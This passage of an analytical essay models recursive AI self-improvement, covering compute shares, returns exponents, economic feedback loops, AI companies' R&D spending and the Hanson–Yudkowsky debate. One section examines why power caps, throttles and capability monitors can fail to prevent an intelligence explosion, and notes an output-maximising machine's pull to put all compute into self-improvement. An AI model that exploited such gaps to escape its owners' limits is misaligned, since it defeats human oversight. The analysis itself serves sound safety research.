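With ρ = 0.05, these give a level of 16 times the starting capability and a share of 40 per cent. Improvement productivity, k, affects the level but not the share, so machines with the same share can differ greatly in intelligence. A machine ten times as good at improving itself would also settle at a 40 per cent share, but it would be 1,600 times as capable as at the start instead of 16.

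Both values are stable. If capability drops from 16 to 12, every computer works on improvement, and the machine recovers in about three and a half months. If capability jumps to 20, every computer works on the queue until decay brings capability back to 16, about four and a half months later. If a fault gives the module half the computers for a month instead of 40 per cent, capability rises to 16.2, the machine suspends improvement for about a week, and the share then returns to 40 per cent. A cruder rule that fixed the share at 40 per cent would also return the machine to 16, but much more slowly, with small deviations halving about every 28 months.

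In this case the share and the level settle, and the growth rate is zero. This happens only if r is below one and there is some lost capability for the module to restore.

### Postponing work for ever

With r = 1, no decay and no deadline, growth at full effort stays at k however capable the machine becomes. If k is below ρ, the machine should put all its effort into work from the start. If k is above ρ, it always does better to delay work, because another month of improvement raises the value of the work to come by more than the delay reduces it. With k = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05, improving for a year before starting work is worth 221 times as much as starting at once, and improving for two years is worth about 49,000 times as much. Every starting date is worse than a later one, so a machine that follows this reasoning never starts work and produces nothing, which is worse than starting on any date.

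*The philanthropist's paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same problem with money. A donor leaves a trust with instructions to keep investing until the money can do as much good as possible. The fund keeps growing, so the executors never give it away and it does no good. Each delay brings a real gain, which makes this problem more severe than the procrastination paradox that Yampolskiy describes, where delay merely loses nothing.

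Diminishing returns alone don't solve the problem. If r is below one but the machine has no deadline, no discount rate and no decay, the return on improvement shrinks without ever reaching zero, so the machine still never starts work. A known deadline solves the problem when r is one or less. Decay combined with diminishing returns also solves it, because further intelligence then takes more computation than it is worth.

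An uncertain end may not be enough to make the machine stop improving itself and start work. A machine with a 5 per cent risk of shutdown each month will run for 20 months on average. If it knew that it had exactly 20 months, it would start work after 18. If it knows only the monthly risk, it always expects another 20 months, so it goes on improving. The chance that it survives five years is about 5 per cent, and in nearly every case it shuts down without having finished a job. The calculation still favours waiting, because the rare survivors would be so capable. Replacing an uncertain deadline with a discount rate, as the commenter on *Toy problem* suggested, gives the right expected values, but it can also favour a plan that almost certainly produces nothing.

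Philosophers and economists have used a similar paradox to argue for discounting. If we gave future people's welfare the same weight as our own, they say, we would invest nearly everything and never enjoy the proceeds. Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, replies that generations acting on this principle could never get trapped in endless saving, and that the real problem comes from being unable to foresee the end of the world. The machine's trouble with the monthly risk of shutdown likewise comes from not knowing when the end will be. But the machine can still get trapped in endless investment, because the calculation assumes that the rate of return on improvement will never change.

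The paradox also depends on an assumption that the machine's goal gives the billionth job of the day the same value as the first. Lucas noted the effect of a similar assumption in his model of economic growth, in which people divide their time between producing goods and building skill, and skill grows as in the basic equation with r = 1. People in the model would put off consumption for ever if extra consumption were worth nearly as much to the rich as to the poor and learning were productive enough.

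Suppose instead that the value of one more job falls as daily output rises, in proportion to output raised to the power −σ. The best share is then constant at

s = (1 − ρ/k)/σ

With σ = 2, doubling daily output cuts the value of the next job to a quarter. The machine spends 45 per cent of its computation on improvement, uses the rest for work, and grows at 22.5 per cent a month for ever. At these values of k and ρ, the machine would keep postponing its work only if σ were below 0.9, meaning that doubling output would leave the next job worth more than about 54 per cent of its previous value.

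According to Lucas, the economist Hirofumi Uzawa's earlier model, from 1965, avoids endless postponement in another way. It counts all consumption equally, but an extra hour of learning adds less when people already spend many hours on it. For the machine, this could mean that capability grows at k·√s instead of k·s. With k = 0.04 and ρ = 0.05, the best share is a constant 25 per cent, and capability grows by 2 per cent a month. Under the original equation, a machine with those values would never improve. Uzawa's assumption doesn't solve the problem for a machine with k = 0.5, however. Any constant share above 1 per cent would then make growth outpace the discount rate, so many plans would have infinite value and the total couldn't be used to rank them.

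In both examples the share is steady and capability grows exponentially. Lucas wanted this result to explain how incomes could keep rising without outside technological progress.

### What a constant share does when r is above one

When r is above one, a constant share determines when the explosion happens but cannot prevent it. Dividing both sides of the basic equation by I^r leaves capability on one side and k·s on the other, so capability at any date depends only on the total effort up to that date. One month at full share has the same effect as ten months at a tenth share.

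With r = 1.5, k = 0.5 and capability starting at 1, the solution is

I = 1/(1 − E/4)²

where E is total effort, measured in months at full share. Capability becomes infinite when E reaches 4. At full share that happens in month 4, and at a tenth it happens in month 40. In general, a constant share s delays the explosion by a factor of 1/s. At a share of a tenth, capability is 4 after 20 months and 16 after 30, then passes 1,600 in month 39. An observer could watch a small, unchanging share for more than two years and see nothing in the share itself to suggest what was coming.

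A falling share prevents the explosion only if total effort never reaches the limit. Suppose the machine halves its share every year. If it starts at 20 per cent, total effort approaches 3.5 months, and capability levels off at about 55 times its starting value. If it starts at 25 per cent, total effort reaches the limit of 4 months, and the explosion comes in month 45, when the share is below 2 per cent. The two policies look nearly the same, so an owner would need good estimates of r and k to know which was safe.

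To hold growth to a chosen exponential rate g, the share has to follow capability:

s = (g/k)·I^(1−r)

To keep capability growing at 5 per cent a month in this example, the share must be 10 per cent at the start, 1 per cent when capability reaches 100 and 0.1 per cent when it reaches 10,000. Total effort then approaches four months but never reaches it. This is a growth-rate equilibrium, but a machine that maximises its output would not keep to it. At a capability of 100, improvement at full effort would return 500 per cent a month, ten times as much as at the start, while the permitted share is a tenth as large. The marginal rule of the earlier examples would therefore put every computer into the module. Such a machine eventually cuts back by itself if r is below one, but if r is above one its owners have to hold it back, and the temptation to relax the limit grows as the machine becomes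 more capable.

Decay complicates the 1/s rule. If the same machine loses 5 per cent of its capability a month, a constant share of 10 per cent exactly offsets the loss at the start, but this balance is unstable. At 12 per cent the machine's capability explodes after 72 months, while at 8 per cent it has fallen by three-quarters by then. A small enough constant share prevents an explosion here, but only by letting the machine's capability decline.

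A rising share cannot sustain the growth rate forever when returns diminish, because the share cannot exceed one, so the growth rate cannot exceed k·I^(r−1). Lucas used this argument to show that if skill gets harder to add as it accumulates, its growth rate must tend to zero however much effort people devote to it. But the decline can be very slow when r is close to one. With r = 0.9 and k = 0.5, the maximum growth rate falls from 50 per cent a month to 5 per cent only after capability has grown ten-billion-fold.

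### Limiting improvement by policy

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, study which outside controls would rule out singular growth. They consider caps on electrical power, throttles that slow computing jobs, and evaluation gates (tests that a system must pass before it continues). They also derive the latest possible date for an explosion if capability grows at least as fast as a·I^p, with p above one. Setting a = k·s and p = 1.5 gives the same dates as above, month 4 at full share and month 40 at a one-tenth share.

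Their main condition for a safe policy depends on the shortest time in which the policy would let the system climb each step in capability. If these times add up to infinity over all the steps, singular growth is impossible. A growth limit of 5 per cent a month meets this condition because every doubling takes at least 14 months. A compulsory one-month evaluation after each doubling also meets it, whatever the value of r, because infinitely many doublings would take infinitely many months.

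A fixed limit on power doesn't necessarily prevent an explosion. Jafari and colleagues prove that it rules out singular growth when, with resources held constant, improvement speeds up no more than in proportion to capability, which amounts to assuming that r is at most one. The machine with a thousand computers runs on a fixed supply of power and still explodes if r is 1.5. Cutting its power to a tenth would delay the explosion from month 4 to month 40, just as a constant share of a tenth would. To prevent the explosion, the limit has to tighten as capability rises.

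Ruling out singular growth is also a weak guarantee. A limit of 5 per cent a month still lets capability multiply about 400 times in ten years, and the condition would even permit the exponential of an exponential that Ord describes. Jafari and colleagues add that capability stays bounded if the permitted speed has a finite maximum, but this holds only over a finite period. A machine that may add one unit a month will eventually pass any level. Owners who want to cap intelligence need a policy that stops improvement at the cap. The paper doesn't describe its controls in detail, so it doesn't show how an operator would enforce such a stop.

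A limit that tightens with capability also requires measuring capability and estimating how strongly it speeds up improvement. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating the exponent from operating records and test results, allowing for noise. Their capability scale is logarithmic, so each unit represents the same proportional fall in the gap between test error and the lowest possible error. The choice of scale matters more than they acknowledge. Suppose r is 1.5 and a monitor records the logarithm of I, which is zero at the start because I begins at 1. The measured exponent would then start near zero and stay below one until capability had risen more than sevenfold. By then, at a constant share, 63 per cent of the time to the explosion would have passed.

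## Work that pays for improvement

A machine with a fixed number of computers loses an hour of improvement for every hour it works. But work can also help it improve, because customers' payments can buy more computers and the jobs themselves can yield data. For example, a machine that translates letters and sees its customers' corrections can use them to train a better translator.

Learning from jobs makes only a modest difference to the best plan. Take the machine with r = 1, k = 0.5 and a deadline in 24 months, whose best plan was to improve itself until 2 months before the end. Suppose full-time work also raises its capability at 10 per cent a month, compared with 50 per cent for full-time improvement. The machine should then switch to work 2.2 months before the end. Even if work raised capability at 40 per cent a month, it should switch only 4 months before the end. The module becomes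 useless only if the machine learns at least as fast from its jobs as from deliberate improvement.

Money has a larger effect, because it lets the number of computers grow along with the machine's ability to use them.

### Writing software and buying hardware

*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, a post by Ben Hoffman, describes an AI whose capability depends on its software, S, and its hardware, H:

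I = S^α·H^β

The exponents are elasticities, so 1 per cent better software raises capability by α per cent, and 1 per cent more hardware raises it by β per cent. The AI writes its own software but has to buy hardware. It puts a share s of its effort into software and spends the rest on paid jobs:

dS/dt = b·s·I

dH/dt = c·(1 − s)·I

Here b is the productivity of software effort, c is the amount of hardware that a unit of paid work buys, and lowercase s is still the improvement share.

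A unit of effort adds αb/S to the growth rate of capability if it goes into software, and βc/H if it goes into earning money for hardware. Whenever one of these is larger, the machine should put all its effort there, which lowers the larger figure until the two match. This is Omohundro's balance of pressures again. To stay in balance, software and hardware must then grow at the same percentage rate, which requires a share of

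s = α/(α+β)

The answer doesn't depend on b or c. If computers cost half as much, the machine ends up with twice as many for the same amount of software, but it still spends the same share of its effort working to pay for them. Economists call this form a Cobb–Douglas production function and use it for businesses that spend a fixed fraction of their budget on each input, whatever the prices.

The share is a stable equilibrium. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, b and c are both 0.2 a month, and S and H start at 1. The machine divides its effort equally and grows at 10 per cent a month. If a fault destroys a fifth of its software at the start, it works only on software for about a month, then returns to an equal split.

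A steady share again does not determine how capability grows. In balance, hardware stays proportional to software, so capability is proportional to S^(α+β), and the model reduces to the basic equation with r = 2 − 1/(α+β). The table sets α equal to β, so the best share is one half in every row.

| α + β | Equivalent r | Capability after 9 months | After 18 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.45 | 1.9 | polynomial |
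| 0.67 | 0.5 | 1.69 | 2.56 | polynomial |
| 1 | 1 | 2.46 | 6.05 | exponential |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 6.0 | 1,000 | singular, at month 20 |

Polynomial growth means that capability rises as a power of the elapsed time, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

Which row applies depends partly on what capability measures. If it measures jobs finished per day, twice as many computers finish twice as many jobs, so β is 1. Any positive α then brings the sum above one, and the model predicts an explosion. Even with α at zero, the machine would grow exponentially, like a bakery that spends its profits on more ovens. If capability measures how hard a problem the machine can solve, a second set of computers may add much less. Hoffman first assumes diminishing returns to hardware, with capability equal to the logarithm of S times H. The best share in that version is still a half, but capability rises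 only about as fast as the logarithm of time.

The prediction of an explosion also assumes that c does not fall as the machine grows. A machine that did ten thousand times as much translation would push down the price of translation, and buying the computers to do it would push up the price of chips. Hoffman allows prices to change only in ways that help the machine, through rising wages and cheaper hardware.

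### When hardware gets cheaper

Hoffman claims that steadily rising wages or falling hardware prices leave the best share at α/(α+β). His own balance condition implies something else. Suppose the hardware that a unit of work buys grows at a rate g. The condition becomes αb/S = βc·e^(gt)/H, and the two sides stay equal only if hardware grows faster than software by g. The machine has to spend more of its effort earning money to achieve that, so its best share is lower:

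s = α/(α+β) − βgS/((α+β)bI)

The post's derivation looks ahead by one short step and holds the price fixed during that step, so it loses the second term.

The size of this term depends on how g compares with bI/S, the rate at which software would grow if the machine worked on nothing else. Let α and β be 0.5 again, and let g be 3 per cent a month, so that the pay for a job buys twice as much hardware about every two years. If software could grow at 20 per cent a month, the best share is 42.5 per cent, fairly close to a half. If it could grow at 6 per cent, the best share is 25 per cent. At 3 per cent, the machine should leave its software alone and spend all its time earning. The claim is therefore a good approximation only when software could grow much faster than g.

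Whether a machine ever reaches that condition depends on α+β. If α+β is one or more, cheaper hardware keeps speeding the machine up, and the correction fades. The machine that starts with a share of 25 per cent reaches 42.5 per cent after about seven years. If α+β is below one, the machine would slow down without cheaper hardware, so its long-run growth stays tied to g. The share then settles at α instead of α/(α+β), however slowly prices fall. With α and β both at 0.25, a quarter of the machine's effort goes to software instead of half.

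When prices are constant, a balanced machine loses nothing by planning only one step ahead, because the split that makes it grow fastest now also leaves it in the best position later. When hardware is getting cheaper, the machine should delay some purchases. If effort spent on software returns 10 per cent a month and hardware becomes 3 per cent cheaper each month, hardware is worth buying now only if it returns at least 13 per cent a month. A machine that plans only one step ahead doesn't account for the falling price, so it buys hardware too early.

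In the example with both exponents at 0.25, a machine that kept its share at a half would end up 15 per cent more capable than one that followed the one-step rule. When α+β is below one, Hoffman's number, α/(α+β), is the constant share that gives the highest capability in the long run, although his argument for it fails.

Investors can also change the division. Their money can buy computers but, by assumption, not better algorithms, because other developers keep theirs secret. If α equals β, software should get half of the total resources, so once investors supply more than half of that total, the machine should stop taking jobs and put all its own effort into software. Hoffman wanted to know how far an AI would depend on trade, because an AI that grows mainly by buying things on the open market is less likely to get far ahead of its rivals than one that grows by secret improvements.

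### When revenue buys compute

Hoffman assumes that earnings rise in proportion to capability. Cunningham and colleagues model the economic feedback loops around AI without specifying that relationship. In their model, more capable AI brings in more revenue, which buys more compute, which raises capability again. An AI company can use the compute to train larger models, run experiments, or run AI systems that do research. Growth also generates data, which raises capability too.

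A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose 1 per cent more capability brings in 0.6 per cent more revenue, and increasing training compute and data together by 1 per cent raises capability by 0.6 per cent. A 1 per cent gain in capability then leads, through that loop, to a further gain of 0.36 per cent. Acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than one.

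To write this in symbols, let (x→y) be the percentage rise in y that a 1 per cent rise in x causes. A is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a given capability takes less training compute, and V is the speed at which A rises. Y is revenue, T is training compute, D is data, E is compute for experiments and K is compute for running AI researchers. The condition is

(I→V)·(A→I) / (1 − (A→V))

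+ (I→Y)·[(T→I) + (D→I)]

+ (I→Y)·(A→I)·[(E→V) + (K→V)] / (1 − (A→V)) > 1

The top line needs no money. Better algorithms make the AI a better researcher, and it then finds better algorithms. The middle line covers revenue the company spends on training and data, and the bottom line covers revenue it spends on research compute. Dividing by 1 − (A→V) accounts for earlier discoveries making later ones easier or harder. The formula assumes that (A→V) is below one, so that algorithms don't accelerate without help from AI. It also assumes that the middle line is below one on its own and that the company's compute and data eventually grow in proportion to its revenue.

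Suppose, using invented numbers, that (I→V) is 0.4, (A→I) and (A→V) are both 0.5, and each of the sums in square brackets is 0.6. The top line is then 0.4, so without revenue the process would slow down. If 1 per cent more capability brings in 0.6 per cent more revenue, the middle and bottom lines each add 0.36, and the total of 1.12 is enough for acceleration. If it brings in only 0.5 per cent more, the total is exactly one. How much more customers will pay for a somewhat better AI can therefore determine whether the process accelerates, even if the research stays the same.

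Hoffman's model is a special case in which revenue and the speed of software progress both rise in proportion to capability. The sum then reduces to α+β, which has to exceed one. In both models, the loop through hardware could produce acceleration without any progress in algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues let Y be either the revenue of one company or the output of a whole economy. A single company can buy more chips without changing their price much, so its loop can run before AI has any large effect on the economy. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening. For a whole economy, they warn that productivity may not grow fast enough to pay for continued investment in AI research. They also expect the larger economic loops to be slow, and leave them out of their rough calibration.

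Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is an example of the company-sized loop. In October 2026 it filed a prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. Its revenue from April to June was 1,368 per cent higher than a year earlier (nearly 15 times as large), while its spending on compute and infrastructure was 300 per cent higher (4 times as large), according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). (I→Y) can't be worked out from these figures, because the company's models improved in the same year that more businesses learned to use them.

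The loop also takes time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its revenue pays for compute it ordered when it was much smaller, and today's orders depend on a forecast. Tom's Hardware adds up the deals named in the filing to about $800 billion, a sum that mixes minimum payments, upper limits and its own estimates. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives a lower figure for the planned spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice Anthropic's annualized April–June revenue. Most of the contracts give Anthropic little freedom to withdraw if the revenue doesn't come.

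Investors can fund the loop during such a gap. Cunningham and colleagues say that outside investment, not current revenue, pays for most of AI developers' spending. Anthropic seems to have relied less on outside investment so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion.

### Serving customers or doing research

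At an AI company, the closest equivalent to the queue is running finished models to answer customers' requests (inference). The closest equivalent to the self-improvement module is research and development (R&D), though people still direct most of it.

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for R&D in 2024 and $1.8 billion on compute for inference, which puts R&D at 74 per cent of the total. The figures come from documents that OpenAI's investors received in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year. They leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. The reports gave $1 billion as one year's share of a research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion. The guess has little effect on the result, since three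 years would raise R&D's share only to 77 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds a roughly even split at OpenAI in 2025. The table compares this with the figures Tom's Hardware derived from Anthropic's filing.

| Company and period | Spending on compute | Serving paying customers | R&D and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 26% | 74% |
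| OpenAI, 2025 | about $17 billion | about 50% | about 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | at most 44% | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at most 27% | at least 66% |

The rest of Anthropic's spending goes to free access to Claude. The shares at the two companies moved in opposite directions, which is some evidence against a constant like α/(α+β), but three years of partial figures from two companies can't settle the question.

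Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, so R&D had roughly 2.7 times as much computation as before, even though its share fell from 74 to about 50 per cent.

Anthropic's choice is more revealing, because the company says customers consistently wanted more computation than it could supply. In the first half of 2026, each dollar it spent on compute to serve them brought in nearly $7 of revenue on average, yet it put two-thirds of its compute into R&D. If it followed the marginal rule, it must have expected the last dollar of R&D compute to be worth at least as much as the sales it gave up. This evidence is only suggestive, because an extra dollar of serving might have earned much less than the average, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split. But it fits Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, in which recursive self-improvement is the core of the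 business plan.

OpenAI has published a small example of compute moving to its next-best use. In August 2026 it restricted work on Astra, then its most capable model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week, and that work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the compute this freed. These figures cover only certain training workloads, but they suggest that a limit on one kind of improvement may push compute into other kinds before any of it goes to serving customers.

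### Experiments, final training runs and AI researchers

AI companies use most of their R&D compute to run experiments, generate training data and train models they never release, rather than for the final training runs that produce their released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that disclosed their spending when they went public.

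| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

For OpenAI, the other 90 per cent was about $4.5 billion. The costs of the final runs are estimates. For GPT-4.5, for instance, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model. Without that model, the share would be about 12 per cent.

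Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier can skip experiments by learning from the leaders what works, which would let them spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this idea and Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence is inconclusive. The figures also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the calculations performed is probably smaller than their share of the cost.

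A self-improvement module may spend most of its computing time finding out which upgrades work. In the five-day upgrade, it would spend half a day making the change and four and a half days on the trials that led to it. A machine that counted only the installation would set its threshold for upgrading far too low.

A developer also has to choose between training a better model and running the present one for longer. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson studied this tradeoff for Epoch AI in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues convert their estimates to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of how capable AI models are. By their conversion, a one-point gain is equivalent to running the old model with 16 to 35 per cent more compute. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate from Epoch AI's data that doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points. By these estimates, doubling training compute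 has the same effect as multiplying the compute for running the model by 2 to 3.9.

That is enough to apply Hoffman's sharing rule. The exponent on training compute is between about 1 and 2, and the exponent on running compute is 1. A developer that wanted the most AI labour from a fixed budget would spend between a half and two-thirds of it on training. The estimate is rough because the conversion divides results from two studies that covered different tasks and model generations. The estimate also ignores experiments, which take most R&D compute in practice.

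None of these divisions isolates the compute that AI systems themselves use to improve AI, which is the closest real counterpart of the improvement share. Cunningham and colleagues looked for public data on the inference compute that companies use for research but found none. They ask AI companies to publish it, partly because spending data can be used to estimate how much each input matters. If a company minimizes its costs, the share of its research budget spent on an input equals that input's elasticity, which reverses the reasoning behind α/(α+β).

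*GPT-5.6* (2026), which announces a new family of OpenAI models, says that the share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. It doesn't give the share itself, but no share can exceed 100 per cent, so this one must have started at 1 per cent or less.

According to OpenAI's September account, by mid-August 2026 the median member of its research staff was using more than $600 a day of inference through coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with some independence. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day. Willison (2026), a programmer, reads OpenAI's chart of the median as showing close to zero in February, about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

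These amounts are at the prices OpenAI charges customers, so the compute probably costs OpenAI less. They are also small compared with the company's other spending. Suppose OpenAI had 1,000 researchers, and each one's agents used an average of $2,000 of inference a day, 250 days a year. The total would be $500 million a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to R&D, as in 2025, the agents would account for about 2 per cent of R&D compute. With three times as many researchers, the figure would be 6 per cent.

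A small share of compute can still supply a lot of labour. By the same account, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. Before June, the agents had worked less time than the staff. An agent may achieve much less in an hour than a researcher does, and people still chose which ideas to pursue.

The share might stay small even if AI systems took over much more of the research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects how a leading AI company might use its computing power as it automates research. It allocates only 5 to 10 per cent to running the AI researchers, compared with 35 per cent to their experiments and 20 per cent to generating training data. On that projection, counting only the compute for running AI researchers would miss most of what the company uses for improvement.

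## Whether returns to self-improvement shrink or grow

The division of compute determines how much effort goes into improvement. Whether that effort ends in an explosion depends mainly on the returns exponent, r, and the examples so far have simply assumed a value for it. The case for a value above one has four premises:

1. A more capable AI does AI research faster.
2. The research makes the AI itself more capable.
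3. The gain from each round of improvement doesn't shrink too fast.
4. No other input, such as computers for experiments, holds the research back.

If any of these fails, growth stops accelerating, though capability may already have risen a long way by then.

### A more capable AI does research faster

For half a century, programs built to keep improving themselves learned for a while and then stalled. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that many people in the field came to call the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, AM and Eurisko, came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but they stalled too. Chimpanzees also learn, but no amount of time would let them build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. Extra capability may therefore add nothing to research until it passes some threshold.

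Hall nevertheless concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible, because he saw no upper limit to what science as a whole can learn. A single scientist may keep a wrong theory for life, but someone with other biases in the community eventually finds the theory that fits. He inferred that a takeoff would need a community of AIs, each as good as a research scientist, and so would come more slowly than many people imagined. A very fast AI of average human intelligence might get a lot of work done without starting a takeoff.

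Copying makes this condition easier to meet. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that soon after an AI can do all of AI research, its developer could run far more copies of it than there are leading human researchers. That would supply the numbers Hall asked for but perhaps not the variety, because copies of one model probably share its blind spots. Hall also predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. That now looks wrong, because OpenAI's coding agents already run for more hours than its research staff work.

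Until AI can do every research task, the remaining human work limits the speed-up. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a blog post that seems to date from 2023, Newman estimates that automating half the tasks is roughly like doubling the number of researchers, and automating 90 per cent is like multiplying it by ten. The multiplier is 1/(1 − f), where f is the automated fraction. At 90 per cent, making the AI a thousand times faster at its own tasks barely speeds up research further, because people still need as long as before for the last tenth. Automating 99 per cent raises the limit on the speed-up from 10 times to 100 times. Before full automation, greater capability therefore helps mainly when it lets AI do more kinds of tasks.

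### The research makes the AI itself more capable

Faster research might improve the world's technology without much improving the machine that did the research. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in a 2008 exchange of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to build better tools, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

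Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and Hanson noted that the tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If the same is true of AI, one machine working alone would soon fall behind everyone else combined.

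Yudkowsky replied that competitors differ in how quickly their output becomes part of themselves, which he called "recursivity". Engelbart's tools didn't alter the brains that designed the next tools. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) extends this argument to all of history. Farming, science and computers all brought compounding gains, but people, unlike an AI, could never reinvest those gains in larger brains or faster neurons. Hanson answered that he didn't see why AIs would build up a bigger advantage than human teams with tools.

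The disagreement is partly about how much of the field's progress comes from the machine itself. If the machine contributes a thousandth of all AI research and shares in the results, doubling its capability speeds up its own improvement by only 0.1 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if it contributes half. Yudkowsky attributes roughly the first view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson hadn't confirmed this was fair. On that view, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and no single system gets far ahead of the others. Hanson still expected dramatic growth, predicting that the world economy would come to double in between a month and a year.

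Hanson's objection is weaker against an AI company than against a lone machine. A company that runs a hundred thousand AI researchers and serves millions of users who report problems already has something like the large community he described.

### Each round's gain does not shrink too fast

The philosopher David Chalmers called a version of this premise the "proportionality thesis". The thesis is that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Suppose a machine's first redesign makes it 10 per cent more capable. If the thesis is true, every later redesign also adds 10 per cent. If each gain is instead half the one before (10 per cent, 5, 2.5 and so on), the machine levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point.

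Gains can also shrink forever without capability levelling off. If each round's gain is 10 per cent divided by the number of the round (10 per cent, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), capability eventually passes any level, although it takes about 620 rounds to double. To tell whether the process converges, we therefore need to know how quickly improvements get harder to find, not just that they do.

Yudkowsky illustrated the possibilities with the first nuclear pile, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on how many new neutrons each neutron led to on average. When the number was below one, the neutron level rose for a while and then settled. At 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut the pile down. Yudkowsky warned that this was an illustration, not evidence that intelligence behaves like uranium.

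He called the equivalent of a number below one an "intelligence fizzle". One argument for a fizzle is that performance on many computing problems rises only with the logarithm of the computation spent. An AI that spends 1,000 units of thought on improving itself would then gain about 6.908 units. If it added those to the original 1,000 and tried again, the gain would be 6.915, and further rounds would barely change it.

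Yudkowsky drew on evolution to argue for an explosion. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, he argued, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* might have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it didn't. He called his short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Newman uses evolution to argue the opposite, because natural selection also improves its own machinery, such as mutation rates, and this has never led to runaway improvement. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because brains may be much harder or easier for natural selection to improve than an AI would be for a researcher.

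Newman's main reason for doubt is that a positive return can still be too small to sustain a loop. He imagines a factory that costs $10 million a year to run and spends $5 million on research that makes it 3 per cent more efficient. The saving is $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself. However, a factory ten times as large would recover the cost in 20 months, and AI research has the same advantage of scale when many copies share an upgrade.

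### Bostrom's ratio and Benthall's objection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the balance as a ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, gives it as

dI/dt = O/R

O is optimization power, the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If the machine supplies the effort, O rises with its intelligence, I. If R is also constant, intelligence grows exponentially, which Benthall counts as an intelligence explosion.

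Benthall objects that recalcitrance may rise too, because a system will probably make the easy improvements first. If R rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and capability grows by the same amount each month. The basic equation can be written in the same terms, with O = s·I and R = I^(1−r)/k. When capability doubles, recalcitrance doubles if r is 0, rises by 41 per cent if r is 0.5, and stays the same if r is 1.

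Benthall then argues that recalcitrance is high for one essential skill, prediction. A machine that predicts by ideal statistical reasoning could try to improve its predictions in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, but only until the calculation is perfect, and faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't sensibly revise the assumptions it held before seeing any data, because it would need data to know which revision was right. It can get better data, but only by interacting with the world. Benthall concludes that a machine can't improve its predictions much by rewriting its own software.

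The limits on accuracy and speed are real, but we can't infer from them how far below them a machine starts. According to OpenAI figures cited by Eth and Davidson, image-recognition programs in 2017 needed an eighteenth of the computation that 2012 programs needed for the same results. An AI that starts many such improvements below its limit could explode before it reaches Benthall's limit. Benthall's point about data is harder to answer. He lists the recalcitrance of data as unknown because it depends on the machine's surroundings, and a machine that learns from its customers' corrections is better placed than one that only rewrites itself.

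### The growth-economics version

Economists have a more exact way to ask whether ideas get harder to find faster than researchers get better at finding them. Ord traces it to a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

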